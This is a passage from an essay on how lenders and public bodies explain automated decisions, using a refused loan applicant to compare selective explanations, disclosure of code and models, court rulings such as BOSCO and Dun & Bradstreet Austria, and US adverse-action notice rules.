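These problems matter more because a lender doesn't choose its reasons the way a friend would. A friend who explains why he is late may make the story neater, but he mostly wants to be understood. A lender also wants to avoid complaints and lawsuits, and to stop applicants from manipulating their scores.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) build their argument on this difference in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In a cooperative context everyone has the same goal, as when a company works with doctors to develop a tool they will use to diagnose skin cancer. In an adversarial context the goals conflict, and their standard example is a bank that refuses someone a loan. They add that explanations build trust only if people can test them and the explainer has to keep dealing with the same people. Someone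 who often gives friends misleading excuses will eventually lose their trust, but Ana may never hear from this lender again.

The lender's interests conflict only partly with Ana's. It would like to have her as a customer once she is a safer borrower, and it has a fair reason to withhold some details from people who would use them to raise their scores without becoming safer. But that reason does not cover last month's rise in the cut-off, because nobody could game the score by knowing about it. Disclosing the rise might, however, lead several people to complain.

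Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call the danger *Explanation Hacking* (2024). The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses the same data in many ways and reports only the analysis that gives the desired result. The published figure may be correct, but readers who don't know about the other analyses will take it too seriously. Similarly, a decider hacks an explanation by choosing, from several true ones, the one that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh are most worried about recourse explanations, which tell people what they could change to get a better result. Such advice takes the decision for granted and leaves all the changing to the applicant, even though it looks generous. It can also steer people. If Ana's lender sold loans for paying off other debts, it would have a commercial reason to mention her debt first.

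Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to aim at understanding instead of advice. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that this is enough for someone who wants to challenge a decision. In their example, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, but also if he had been white. Even if experience was the main reason by some technical measure, the fact about his race gives him grounds for a challenge. An employer that gives only the main reason won't tell him this fact, and neither will one that gives only practical advice, since he cannot change his race. American credit notices must give the real grounds for a refusal because otherwise, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out, a creditor could cover up discrimination with an innocuous reason.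 Kenji's lack of experience is an innocuous reason, but it is also a real ground for rejecting him.

A company can end up with self-serving explanations even if nobody intends it. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. For half of them, the algorithm had counted being a woman against the applicant. In that half, 55% of those who got no explanation wrote a critical comment, compared with 38% of those who got counterfactual explanations about the amount and length of the loan. Feature attributions made no difference (also 55%), and the full points table made little (51%). A bank that tested explanations on its customers and kept whichever drew the least criticism would therefore choose the one that didn't mention sex. This evidence is weak, because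 the drop in critical comments was the only one of twelve comparisons with the unexplained refusal to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. Fewer people also wanted to contest the decision after a counterfactual explanation (37% against 58%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

### Justifying the refusal instead

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks lenders are selecting from the wrong material. Explanation software selects from inputs and weights because its main users are engineers who want to improve their models. A refused applicant needs something she can use to answer the lender. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive entitles her to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the significance and effects of any automated processing, and lets her express her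 own point of view. In Górski's opinion, technical explanations comply with such rules on paper but give her nothing she can use, which makes the right to an explanation a "regulatory fiction".

Górski's alternative depends on a distinction between how people reach a conclusion and how they justify it. Like Zerilli and colleagues, Górski notes that nobody asks human decision-makers about their neurons, but uses the comparison to ask more of deciders rather than less. People expect a judge to state the facts and the relevant rules and argue from them to the verdict. A judge who relies on an expert cannot just report that the expert has decided the case. Similarly, a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by pointing to a score.

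In Ana's case, this would change which causes the lender has to mention. It would need to state its lending policy and explain why it treats recent applications as a sign of risk and why 560 points are too few. It could hardly do this without mentioning the cut-off.

Justification does, though, leave a self-interested lender more freedom than explanation in one respect. Górski accepts the legal realists' view that the reasons a judge publishes can differ from the biases and intuitions behind the verdict. A lender could likewise argue persuasively for a refusal that its program had based on other factors. To prevent this, the law would have to require the lender to give only reasons it acted on, and checking that would again take a causal account of the score.

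### Options, questions and duties

The lender can reduce some of these problems by describing several ways to get the loan instead of one. Ana knows her rent and savings, so she can choose between less debt and fewer applications better than the lender can. This is a good reply to the complaint about bad advice but a weaker one to the complaint about self-interest, because the lender still writes the list and can fill it with changes that only Ana would have to make.

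Letting Ana ask her own questions would give the lender less control over which reasons she hears. Some companies already offer tools for this, such as Credit Karma's credit score simulator. Huang and Grote propose that affected people should be able to query the decider's own model a limited number of times. They discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who did badly on the personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. An employer that chose the explanation itself might have told him that he would have got the job with a PhD. With a query tool, he could have asked whether a better test result would have got him an interview.

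Behm would have had to suspect the test first, so Huang and Grote also want case workers who know what to ask. The number of questions can grow quickly, because people have to test suspect features in combination. An applicant might find that neither being white nor being a man would have helped alone, but that being a white man would have. Ten such features have 1,023 combinations. Some errors have a simpler remedy. If the lender showed Ana the data it held on her, she could see whether one of her debts was out of date.

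Each answer also reveals a little about the model. If the tool showed Ana her score, she could work out the lender's table of points by changing one input at a time. Barocas and colleagues expect companies that worry about trade secrets and gaming to allow little of this exploration, and Huang and Grote accept a limit on queries partly to protect other people's personal data. But a legislature could require companies to allow more than they would voluntarily. A more serious weakness in Ana's case is that a tool limited to changes in her own data would never show her that 560 points were enough last month.

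The lender could also ask Ana about her circumstances and fit the explanation to them. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because to respect her choices the lender would have to find out about her rent, her health and her plans for a family, and she would lose some of her privacy. People tell their lawyers such things without feeling that they have given up control of their lives, but a lawyer, unlike a lender, has a duty to act in the interests of the person sharing the information.

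Barocas and colleagues suggest that perhaps the lender should owe Ana a fiduciary duty, like the one lawyers owe their clients, at least when it chooses what to explain. The lender could still refuse Ana, but it would have to give her the explanation that served her best, which would probably include the higher cut-off and the loan at 9%. This duty would be hard to enforce, because Ana sees only one letter and cannot tell whether the lender could have written a better one. Even an auditor may not be able to tell. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, found that hand-picked explanations can be hard to distinguish from honest ones even with full access to the procedure. If the auditor has to rely on what the decider discloses, the decider can look at the possible explanations first and then announce a ranking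 rule that puts its favourite at the top.

Deciders could not change their explanation method to suit each case if they had to commit to one beforehand. Barocas and colleagues ask deciders to disclose, at the very least, how they generate explanations. *ExpProof* (2025) presents a cryptographic way to hold them to a method fixed in advance. The decider publishes a commitment to one model and one set of explanation settings, then proves for each explanation that it used them, without revealing the model. A lender could still commit to a method that leaves the lender's own policies out of every explanation.

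### What the critics need to show

The critics' case is stronger when the decider has more explanations to choose from. Ana's lender has only a handful of factors and a cut-off to cite, so an outsider who saw the points table could soon list every explanation it could have given. More complex models offer more choice. Bordt and colleagues report over 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a widely used credit dataset with 20 features.

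A wide choice of reasons does harm only if it misleads people or leaves them worse off. The family that gets its assets below the limit and still can't have the flat is clearly harmed, even if nobody intended it. The fall in critical comments in John-Mathews's experiment is harder to interpret, because people may complain less without believing anything false.

To defeat the case for regulated partial explanations, the critics also need to show that even good rules would leave deciders too much discretion. Bordt and colleagues argue that neither explanation methods nor regulation can fully align a decider's interests with the public good, and that anyone who wants to leave the decider no discretion must forbid opaque models. Removing all discretion is a very high standard, and rules can help without meeting it. Accounting rules leave companies some freedom in how they present their profits,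 and investors are still better off with the rules than without them. A rule that made lenders disclose any recent change in their cut-off would likewise repair the worst omission in Ana's letter, even if it left them much discretion elsewhere.

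## The view that accountability needs the source code and the model itself

Even if a law specified which facts Ana's lender had to include in its letter, the lender would still write the letter. Supporters of disclosure argue that if any selection of facts can mislead, decision-makers should hand over the whole system and let other people do the selecting. A consumer group could then work out for itself why Ana's application was rejected, and a journalist could run ten thousand invented applicants through the program to see who is turned down.

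The argument is strongest for problems that no single letter can reveal. If the points table has a mistake, thousands of people may each get a letter that presents the mistake as a fact about them, and none of them can see the pattern. An explanation can also be false, and the reader usually has nothing to check it against. Public bodies have a further reason to disclose, because their programs often apply the law, and citizens can normally read the laws they live under.

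### What an outsider can do with each part

The parts of the "whole system" are useful for different things. Programmers write the source code, and training produces the weights. Decision records are what the decider stored about each case, such as the inputs, the score, the cut-off at the time and the program version.

| Disclosed | What an outsider can do | What the outsider still doesn't know |
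|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read the rules that programmers wrote and look for mistakes in them | Any rules the model learned from data; whether the decider really runs this version |
| Weights, with the code to run them | Run the model on any file, change one fact at a time, test it on invented people | Why the model learned what it did; what data the decider held on a particular person |
| Training data | Look for errors, gaps and bias in past cases; train a similar model | What the decider's own model learned from the data |
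| Decision records | Reconstruct past decisions and compare how different groups fared | How the system would treat a new kind of case; why it has the rules it has |

Ana's lender could publish its points table and cut-off in a page or two. With those and the data the lender holds on her, Ana could check the whole calculation herself. For Ana, the table would be a better explanation than the letter because it would show how many points she lost for her payment record, her credit history and each recent application. She could then object that the lender had counted three quotes for one car loan separately.

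Even so, she couldn't learn from the table why she would have got the loan last month. A page published today shows a cut-off of 600, and only a dated record of earlier versions would show that it used to be 550. Someone who asks for "the algorithm" and gets the current version has therefore also received only a selection of the causes.

Suppose the lender used a neural network with 330 million weights, like Nubank's, and published them all. At two bytes each, they would take up 660 megabytes, which fits easily on a laptop. Ana could not learn from reading them why she was refused. But a debt charity could run the network on her file, change one fact at a time, and look for the easiest change she could make to get the loan. It could also check whether an otherwise identical applicant from another neighbourhood would have got the loan. The best argument for open weights as a remedy is that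 the lender would no longer be the only one able to compute explanations.

Besides the weights, the charity would need the exact data that the lender fed into the network, the code that turned Ana's transactions into numbers, and the cut-off, which is not part of the network. Its explanation to Ana would again be short and selective, although this time she could choose who decided what to include.

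### Programs that apply written rules

The clearest court success for disclosure concerns BOSCO, a Spanish program that applies rules set out in law. It went into service in 2017 and checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, BOSCO returns a green or red flag, and the company must follow it. BOSCO does not explain why an applicant is ineligible.

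In 2018 Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors Spanish public bodies, asked for BOSCO's source code, functional specification and test cases. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) recounts that Spain's transparency council granted it everything except the code. The specification and test cases were enough to show that BOSCO was turning away people entitled to the discount. Civio told the courts that the program wrongly refused widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention.

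These documents describe in ordinary language what a program should do, so they expose mistakes in the design but not mistakes a programmer made when turning a sound design into code. Civio wanted the code so it could check whether BOSCO also had coding errors.

Two lower courts ruled against Civio, which had to pay €3,500 in costs. The government's experts had warned that an attacker who studied the code might find an unknown weakness and use it to reach applicants' personal data or mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reversed these decisions in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) and gave Civio the right to see the code. It held that the ministry's functional explanation was not enough, because without the code nobody could check exactly whether the program's instructions matched the legal conditions for the discount.

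The court's reasons are closely tied to BOSCO. The program decides claims to a social right, refused applicants receive no reasons, and because it runs automatically, a single error can harm a great many people. The court also noted that Spain had no independent authority to check such programs. If Spain had one, the case for giving the code to a private foundation would be somewhat weaker.

The judges took the objections seriously but found them too general. They rejected Civio's argument that a public program, like a regulation, has no copyright protection. But copyright exists mainly to reward authors and let them recover their investment, and the state had created BOSCO to perform a public duty, not to compete in a market. The ministry could limit the remaining risk by making Civio keep the code confidential or promise not to use it for other purposes. The experts had described a security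 risk that comes with disclosing any code, so treating it as decisive would mean never disclosing code. The judges added that outside scrutiny can also make a program safer, and that Spain had published the code of its contact-tracing app during the COVID-19 pandemic.

It is less clear what the code itself has added. In August 2026, Civio's page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, still described the code as a way to find out whether there were further errors, and did not report any. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio is preparing to use the judgment to request other algorithms, including some from the social security and public employment services.

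In its appeal, Civio had cited a ruling by Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State. After a school reform in 2015, the Italian education ministry used a program to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some ended up far from home, although colleagues with lower rankings got posts nearer to where they wanted to live. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court held that an algorithm used by a public body must be knowable in all its aspects, including who wrote it, how they developed it, which priorities it applies and which data it uses. In judgment 8472 that December, it added that a company that supplies such a tool to the state cannot invoke trade secrecy to keep it closed.

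The teachers won their case in April because nobody could understand how the program had produced the postings, not because the code had revealed a particular mistake. Besides the code, the court required the ministry to provide an explanation that translated the program's "technical rule" into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges could read it.

An outsider can compare the code of programs like these with the law it is supposed to apply. But Ana's lender is free to set its own lending policy, so even someone who had read all its code might have no standard for calling the cut-off of 600 a mistake.

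### Learned models and company secrets

The code is the least informative part of a model that learns from data. Rotterdam used such a model until 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the model, the city released the code, a list of the inputs and some evaluations, and only later the trained model. Lighthouse also obtained the training data, and published its findings with the magazine WIRED in *Suspicion Machines* (2023).

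The list of 315 inputs already showed that the model used people's age, sex and language skills, as well as caseworkers' personal impressions of them. It didn't show how much each input mattered or in which direction. The reporters used the trained model to score invented people, changed their characteristics, and found that the model tended to give higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. The training data showed that the model had learned from data on about 12,700 people whom the city had investigated in the past. Disclosure achieved what its supporters promise in this case, since a letter to one welfare recipient could not have revealed these patterns.

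In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted much less disclosure. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after the judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether someone will reoffend. Loomis could see his scores and the answers about him used to calculate them, but the program's owner treated the method of weighing those answers as a trade secret. The court decided that he had enough because he could check whether the answers were accurate. But it required future reports to warn judges that the company had not disclosed how the program worked, and it barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. The same disclosure would let Ana check how many recent applications the lender had counted, but not how many points it had deducted for them.

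For *Machine Bias* (2016), the journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues studied COMPAS without its code. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company disputed that this was the right measure of fairness. The comparison needed only decision records and outcomes, but the journalists could not tell from these which of the program's inputs produced the difference.

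The Houston teachers' case shows that code can be insufficient even for an expert. Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and it could dismiss teachers whose scores were low. The teachers' union sued, but its expert could not reproduce the scores despite having far more access to the software than any teacher. Each score also depended on data about other teachers, so the district warned that correcting one mistake could change everyone else's results. In 2017 a federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

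The judge did not order the company to publish its software. He reasoned that the proper remedy for a secret process that violates people's rights is to stop using it, which leaves the trade secret intact. The public body can then either use a score that people can check or decide without relying on the score. But this reasoning rests on the constitutional duty of American public bodies to follow fair procedures, and a private lender has no such duty to Ana.

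A company can also choose to publish a good deal without letting outsiders test much. In March 2023 Twitter, now X, released much of the code that chooses which posts its users see, and it soon added the formula that ranks them. The formula multiplied the estimated probability of each way a user might react to a post by a fixed number and added up the results. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so a reply added 27 times as much to a post's score as an equally likely like. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called this formula the most useful part of the release in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). But the company had not released the trained models that estimate the probabilities, or the data behind them, so outsiders could not run the system or find out why a particular post had reached a particular person. It had also left out the code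 for advertising and for much of its content moderation.

What was useful in Twitter's release was a human choice that fitted on a few lines, as Ana's cut-off would.

### The European court's answer

The customer who could not get a €10 phone contract in Austria, known as CK, had trouble finding out how she had been scored. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit assessor to give her meaningful information about the scoring, but the company went to court, citing a trade secret. It had told her only her score and that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough to understand the score. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had complied, although it had told CK nothing more. The case eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gave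 its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the dispute began.

CK sued again, and the court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that she received for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

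This is almost exactly Ana's points table. The expert also wanted CK to receive the scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had told the truth.

She had good reason to check the company's explanation, because the information it sent her indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court reasoned that if a company can give such an explanation, a right to information is worth little unless somebody can verify what the company says.

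The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people access to data about themselves and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The European judges held that this entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The judges based this on the purpose of the right, which is to help people express their point of view and contest the decision. People can't do either with an explanation they can't follow. A company still has this duty when its system is complicated.

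They also suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. That is in effect a counterfactual explanation, so it would let Ana's lender leave out the change in its cut-off. The broader phrase helps her more, since a cut-off of 600 is surely part of the procedure the lender actually applied, though last month's cut-off is less clearly part of it.

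This judgment is the best legal authority against the idea that handing over the system is enough, but it is a much weaker argument against handing it over along with an explanation. The judges objected to providing a complex formula on its own, and Ana's points table is not complex. A lender that sent the table with two sentences of guidance could reasonably say that it had been concise and complete about the score.

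The ruling on trade secrets also allows for disclosure, though not necessarily to CK. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

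Seven months later the Tribunal Supremo ordered the disclosure of BOSCO's code without contradicting any of this. The Spanish court noted that the GDPR's duty to explain does not require anyone to provide source code, but does not rule it out either. It was applying a freedom of information law to a request from an organisation that wanted to check a program for everybody, whereas CK wanted to know what had happened to her.

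### Proof without publication

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Most people can't read code, and even experts may fail to predict from it how a program will behave. A theorem in computer science rules out any general method for predicting this. The published code may not be the version in use, and the result may depend on data or settings outside the code. In a visa lottery, for example, the code can show that the method of drawing is fair, but nobody can repeat the draw without the random numbers the computer used.

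They want each decider to prove that it fixed its rules before it saw a person's file and applied the same rules to everyone. The decider can use cryptography to prove this while keeping the rules secret. In Ana's case, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its points table and cut-off. This is a short string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rules from it, and the lender can't change them later without being caught.
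2. The lender makes a similar commitment to the data in Ana's file.
3. When it refuses her, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof. This lets anyone verify that the committed rules, applied to the committed data, lead to a refusal, but it reveals neither the rules nor the data.
4. If she complains, a court can order the lender to open the envelopes and compare their contents with what it told her.

A side effect of the commitments would have helped Ana. The lender would have had to publish a new commitment when it raised its cut-off, so anyone could have seen that its rules changed last month, though not how.

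The proof shows that the lender followed its rules, but those rules may still be foolish or discriminatory. Kroll and colleagues recognise this and suggest that designers also build in properties lawmakers care about, so that the program can be shown to have them. The proof would give Ana a mathematical guarantee that the lender refused her correctly by its own standards, but no explanation. For large neural networks, computing such proofs also takes far more work than running the model. Still, the scheme addresses one complaint that publication alone can't, because it links the rules an inspector sees to the decision Ana got.

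### Gaming, secrecy and privacy

The common objections to disclosure apply much more to some parts of a system and some recipients than to others. Gaming is no reason to hide a program like BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are already in published law. It is a better reason to hide how a fraud model works, but even Rotterdam's model used some factors, such as age, that people could not change to lower their risk score. For Ana's lender, the factor most open to gaming is recent applications, which people can time to suit the formula. Payment record is much safer to disclose, because people improve it by paying bills on time, which the lender wants.

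Commercial secrecy deserves more weight when a company has paid to develop a model and competes with others. The Spanish court replied that the state was not trying to sell BOSCO, but that reply doesn't apply to a private lender. Even so, the lender can show its model to a regulator without giving it to competitors. It would also have a hard time arguing that last month's cut-off is valuable enough to keep secret.

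Privacy is the strongest objection to publishing training data. Rotterdam's data described the private lives of thousands of welfare recipients, and Nubank trained its network on its customers' records. Removing names may not be enough, because a few details about age, family and payments can identify someone. Trained models can leak data too. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), recovered real people's names and phone numbers from a language model just by prompting it. Source code seldom raises this problem. The Tribunal Supremo dismissed the data protection objection because BOSCO's code contained no applicants' data.

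Together, these objections make a fairly good case against publishing everything to everyone. They are much weaker against giving everything to an auditor bound by confidentiality, an arrangement that most serious proposals for disclosure could accept. The remaining question is whether an auditor's access would make the letter to Ana unnecessary.

### What an auditor can do for Ana

Suppose an auditor sees the lender's code, model, training data and records, and Ana gets no explanation. The auditor might discover that the model treats women worse, or that the points table contains an error, and Ana would benefit without knowing it. But some mistakes are only in her file, such as the car-loan quotes that were counted separately or an out-of-date debt. Ana knows about these and the auditor does not, so she would have to mention them, and she has no reason to unless someone tells her which facts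 counted.

An explanation that no auditor can check is also unsafe. CK noticed that something was wrong because the company's information contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a low score and a plausible reason for it, she would have had no grounds for suspicion, even if the reason was false. An auditor could have run her data through the model and compared the result with what the company told her. Disclosure to auditors can therefore let them check a selected explanation, though it does not replace one.

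How much an auditor catches depends on what the audit is for. An auditor can fairly easily check that a stated reason lowered someone's score. It is harder to tell whether the decider picked that reason because it was convenient, and Hinns and colleagues found that even full access to the procedure may not settle this. An auditor looking for omissions would easily find the one in Ana's letter, because the lender's dated records would show the cut-off rising from 550 to 600. But an auditor who only had to confirm that the lender's two reasons were true would pass the letter, since both are.

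## The view that law should fix how reasons are chosen: American credit notices

An auditor checking a letter for omissions needs to know what it should have contained. Supporters of regulation want the law to settle this in advance, so that lenders still give short explanations but must choose their reasons by a public rule. The United States has had such a system since the 1970s, the longest-running of its kind. Lenders that refuse credit must state their principal reasons, and federal rules govern where those reasons come from, how specific they must be and how lenders may rank them.

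Supporters of this view can accept most of the critics' points about self-interest, which are a good argument against letting lenders choose which reasons to give. Regulation also avoids the main drawbacks of full disclosure, because a lender can follow a rule about reasons without publishing its model.

### Two aims for one letter

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusals. The Senate committee behind the amendment expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain themselves. It also wanted refused applicants to learn where their credit was weak. Applicants could then correct a lender that had acted on wrong information.

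These aims can favour different reasons, because applicants cannot change everything that counted against them. The rules mostly favour exposing discrimination. Under the official commentary, a lender that marked an applicant down for the age of their car has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The detailed rules are in section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. It can include its reasons or just tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them. If Ana's lender had done the latter, she would have had 60 days to ask, and she would not have learned the reasons unless she did.

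Applicants can sue a lender that breaks these rules for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), the car maker's finance company had refused a man a car loan and told him that his credit references were insufficient, a phrase from the official sample form. A federal appeals court held that the phrase was too vague for him to know what was wrong with his record, and that the company should also have told him it had used a credit report. Using the official form's wording is therefore not enough to protect a lender.

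### What counts as a reason

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve in 2011. The official commentary on section 1002.9, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, contains the rules on selection:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
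- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The ban on leaving out a principal reason is the main protection against a self-serving lender. If a lender's program refused people because of their profession, the lender could not blame their income instead. But the commentary requires little detail about each factor. Ana's letter mentioned "too many" recent applications, when the lender only had to write "recent credit applications".

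Some lenders combine a program with human judgement, and the commentary sets out which part of the process they must explain. Suppose Ana's lender had sent everyone with 550 to 599 points to a loan officer, and the officer had refused her. The lender would have had to give reasons from both the scoring and the officer's review. If she had instead passed the scoring and the officer had then refused her, the lender's reasons could have come only from factors the officer reviewed. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender has to name that fact.

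### Ranking Ana's reasons

For a scoring system, the commentary describes a calculation. The lender takes a reference number of points for each factor, subtracts the applicant's points, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. In symbols, the shortfall on factor j is

rⱼ − sⱼ

where sⱼ is what Ana earned and rⱼ is the reference. The commentary names two references. One is the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other is the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method with "substantially similar" results. Measuring from the maximum is not one of the two named methods, so a lender can use it only if it meets this test.

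The table shows Ana's shortfalls from all three references. For the last column, suppose the lender's applicants average 170 points for payment record, 125 for length of history, 110 for debt, 75 for recent applications and 155 for income. That could happen if many of them were older people with long, clean records.

| Factor | Ana's points | Short of the maximum | Short of applicants who just passed | Short of all applicants |
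|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 145 | 65 | 5 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 95 | 85 | 5 | 30 |
| Debt relative to income | 95 | 55 | 20 | 15 |
| Recent credit applications | 55 | 45 | 30 | 20 |
| Income | 170 | 0 | −15 | −15 |

Compared with the average for people who narrowly passed, Ana's main problems are recent applications and debt. Compared with the average for all applicants, or with the maximum, they are the length of her history and her payment record. The commentary allows both comparisons with averages, so the lender could lawfully have sent her either pair of reasons, even though the two pairs have nothing in common.

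The lender could perhaps also have measured how far Ana's points fell below the maximum for each factor. This puts the same two factors first as measuring from the average for all applicants does, though it reverses the order of the next two. But the lender would presumably have to show similar results for its other applicants too, and the commentary doesn't explain how similar they must be. Measuring from the maximum is also biased, because it makes factors with many points available look important even when almost nobody earns them all, and people who got the loan may have fallen nearly as far short.

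Comparing Ana with people who just passed better explains why she didn't get the loan, because she didn't need to match the average applicant to get it. Her credit history earned 30 points fewer than the average applicant's but only 5 fewer than that of people who just passed. A letter that put her history first would describe how she differs from the lender's usual applicants, many of whom scored more than they needed.

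If the lender gives four reasons, both comparisons name the same factors, because every factor except income appears. This removes the lender's discretion only because Ana's model has just five factors. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the choice of reference could easily change which four factors are named. Listing four reasons would also put a shortfall of 5 points beside one of 30 without showing that one is larger.

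These rules have reduced but not removed the lender's discretion over reasons, which Barocas and colleagues objected to. The lender can't invent a reason or hide the factor its chosen method ranks first, but it can still choose the method. A regulator could prevent lenders from choosing the method case by case by requiring each one to use a single reference for every applicant, and an auditor could easily check compliance.

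### Why the cut-off never appears

Under the commentary, the reasons for a refusal by a scoring system must relate only to factors that the system scored. The cut-off isn't one of those factors, so whatever reference is chosen, the reasons will leave out the most important fact for Ana's question about last month.

Regulation B also rules out the simplest way of giving the changed standard as the reason. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the provision, under which a lender has not given sufficient reasons if it merely states that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score, or that it relied on its "internal standards or policies". The rule is sensible, because without it every lender could write "you did not meet our standards" and tell applicants nothing about themselves. But lawmakers were guarding against lenders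 that cited a standard to hide the applicant's weaknesses, whereas Ana's lender has cited her weaknesses and hidden a change in its standard.

The lender's letter therefore complies with the rules, which limit what counts as a principal reason. They don't appear to stop a lender from adding a sentence about the cut-off, but they give it no reason to do so.

A rise in the cut-off can change an applicant's reasons without appearing among them. Suppose a lender raises its cut-off from about 550 points to about 600. A man with 540 points applies before and after the rise with the same file, and the lender refuses him both times. If it compares him with people who just passed, it uses people who scored about 550 the first time and about 600 the second. The two groups may differ from him most on different factors, so he could get two letters with different reasons and conclude that something in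 his file had changed. If the lender compares him with all applicants, he gets much the same letter twice.

### A second list from the credit bureau

Ana could also receive another set of reasons under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If a lender refuses her partly because of a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's record of how she has repaid her debts, it must tell her where the report came from. Since July 2011, the lender must also disclose any credit score it used, along with information about that score (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

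That information includes the key factors that lowered the score. The Act defines these as all the relevant elements or reasons, in order of their effect on the score, and generally limits the list to four. A lender can add a fifth if one of the key factors is the number of inquiries about the person's report. The definition seems stricter than the rule on principal reasons because it prescribes an order. But it doesn't specify what to measure each effect against, so a company that calculates scores faces the same choice as Ana's lender.

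The commentary treats the lists as separate duties, so a lender that passes on the key factors behind a bureau's score must still explain its own refusal. Ana might learn that using most of her credit card limit had lowered her bureau score, and that the lender refused her because of recent credit applications. Both could be true, since the bureau scored her record and the lender scored her application, but she could reasonably wonder which problem to fix first.

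The two Acts also cover different organisations. Only creditors must state principal reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers employers, landlords and insurers, but only when they rely on a consumer report. An employer that ranks job applicants using just their application forms and its own tests does not have to give them a list of reasons under either Act, though newer state laws, such as Colorado's 2026 law, apply beyond credit.

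### When a model has no points table

The methods in the commentary date from 1982, when credit scoring mostly meant adding up points. A neural network doesn't give Ana 55 points for recent applications, so a lender has no such number to compare with somebody else's 85. The CFPB acknowledged in its archived post *Innovation spotlight* that lenders might be unsure how to apply the methods to modern models, or how to describe reasons that depend on relationships between several factors.

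Lenders can use feature attribution to produce numbers that take the place of points. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The program starts with a reference applicant and changes each factor to Ana's value, one at a time, recording how much the score moves at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the factors and averages the results for each factor. For a model that only adds points, the result for each factor is sⱼ − rⱼ, which is the commentary's difference with the sign reversed. For such a model, Shapley values and the commentary's method would therefore rank Ana's reasons the same way if they used the same reference.

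They may differ when factors interact. Suppose a model deducts 40 points from anyone who has both high debt and several recent applications, but deducts nothing for only one of these. If the program adds the high debt first, the score doesn't change until it adds the applications, so the applications appear to account for all 40 points. In the opposite order, the debt does. Averaging the two orders gives each factor 20 points. A letter that lists both factors is accurate, but the applicant could easily think that each one lowers her score by itself, or that she has to fix both, when fixing either would restore all 40 points.

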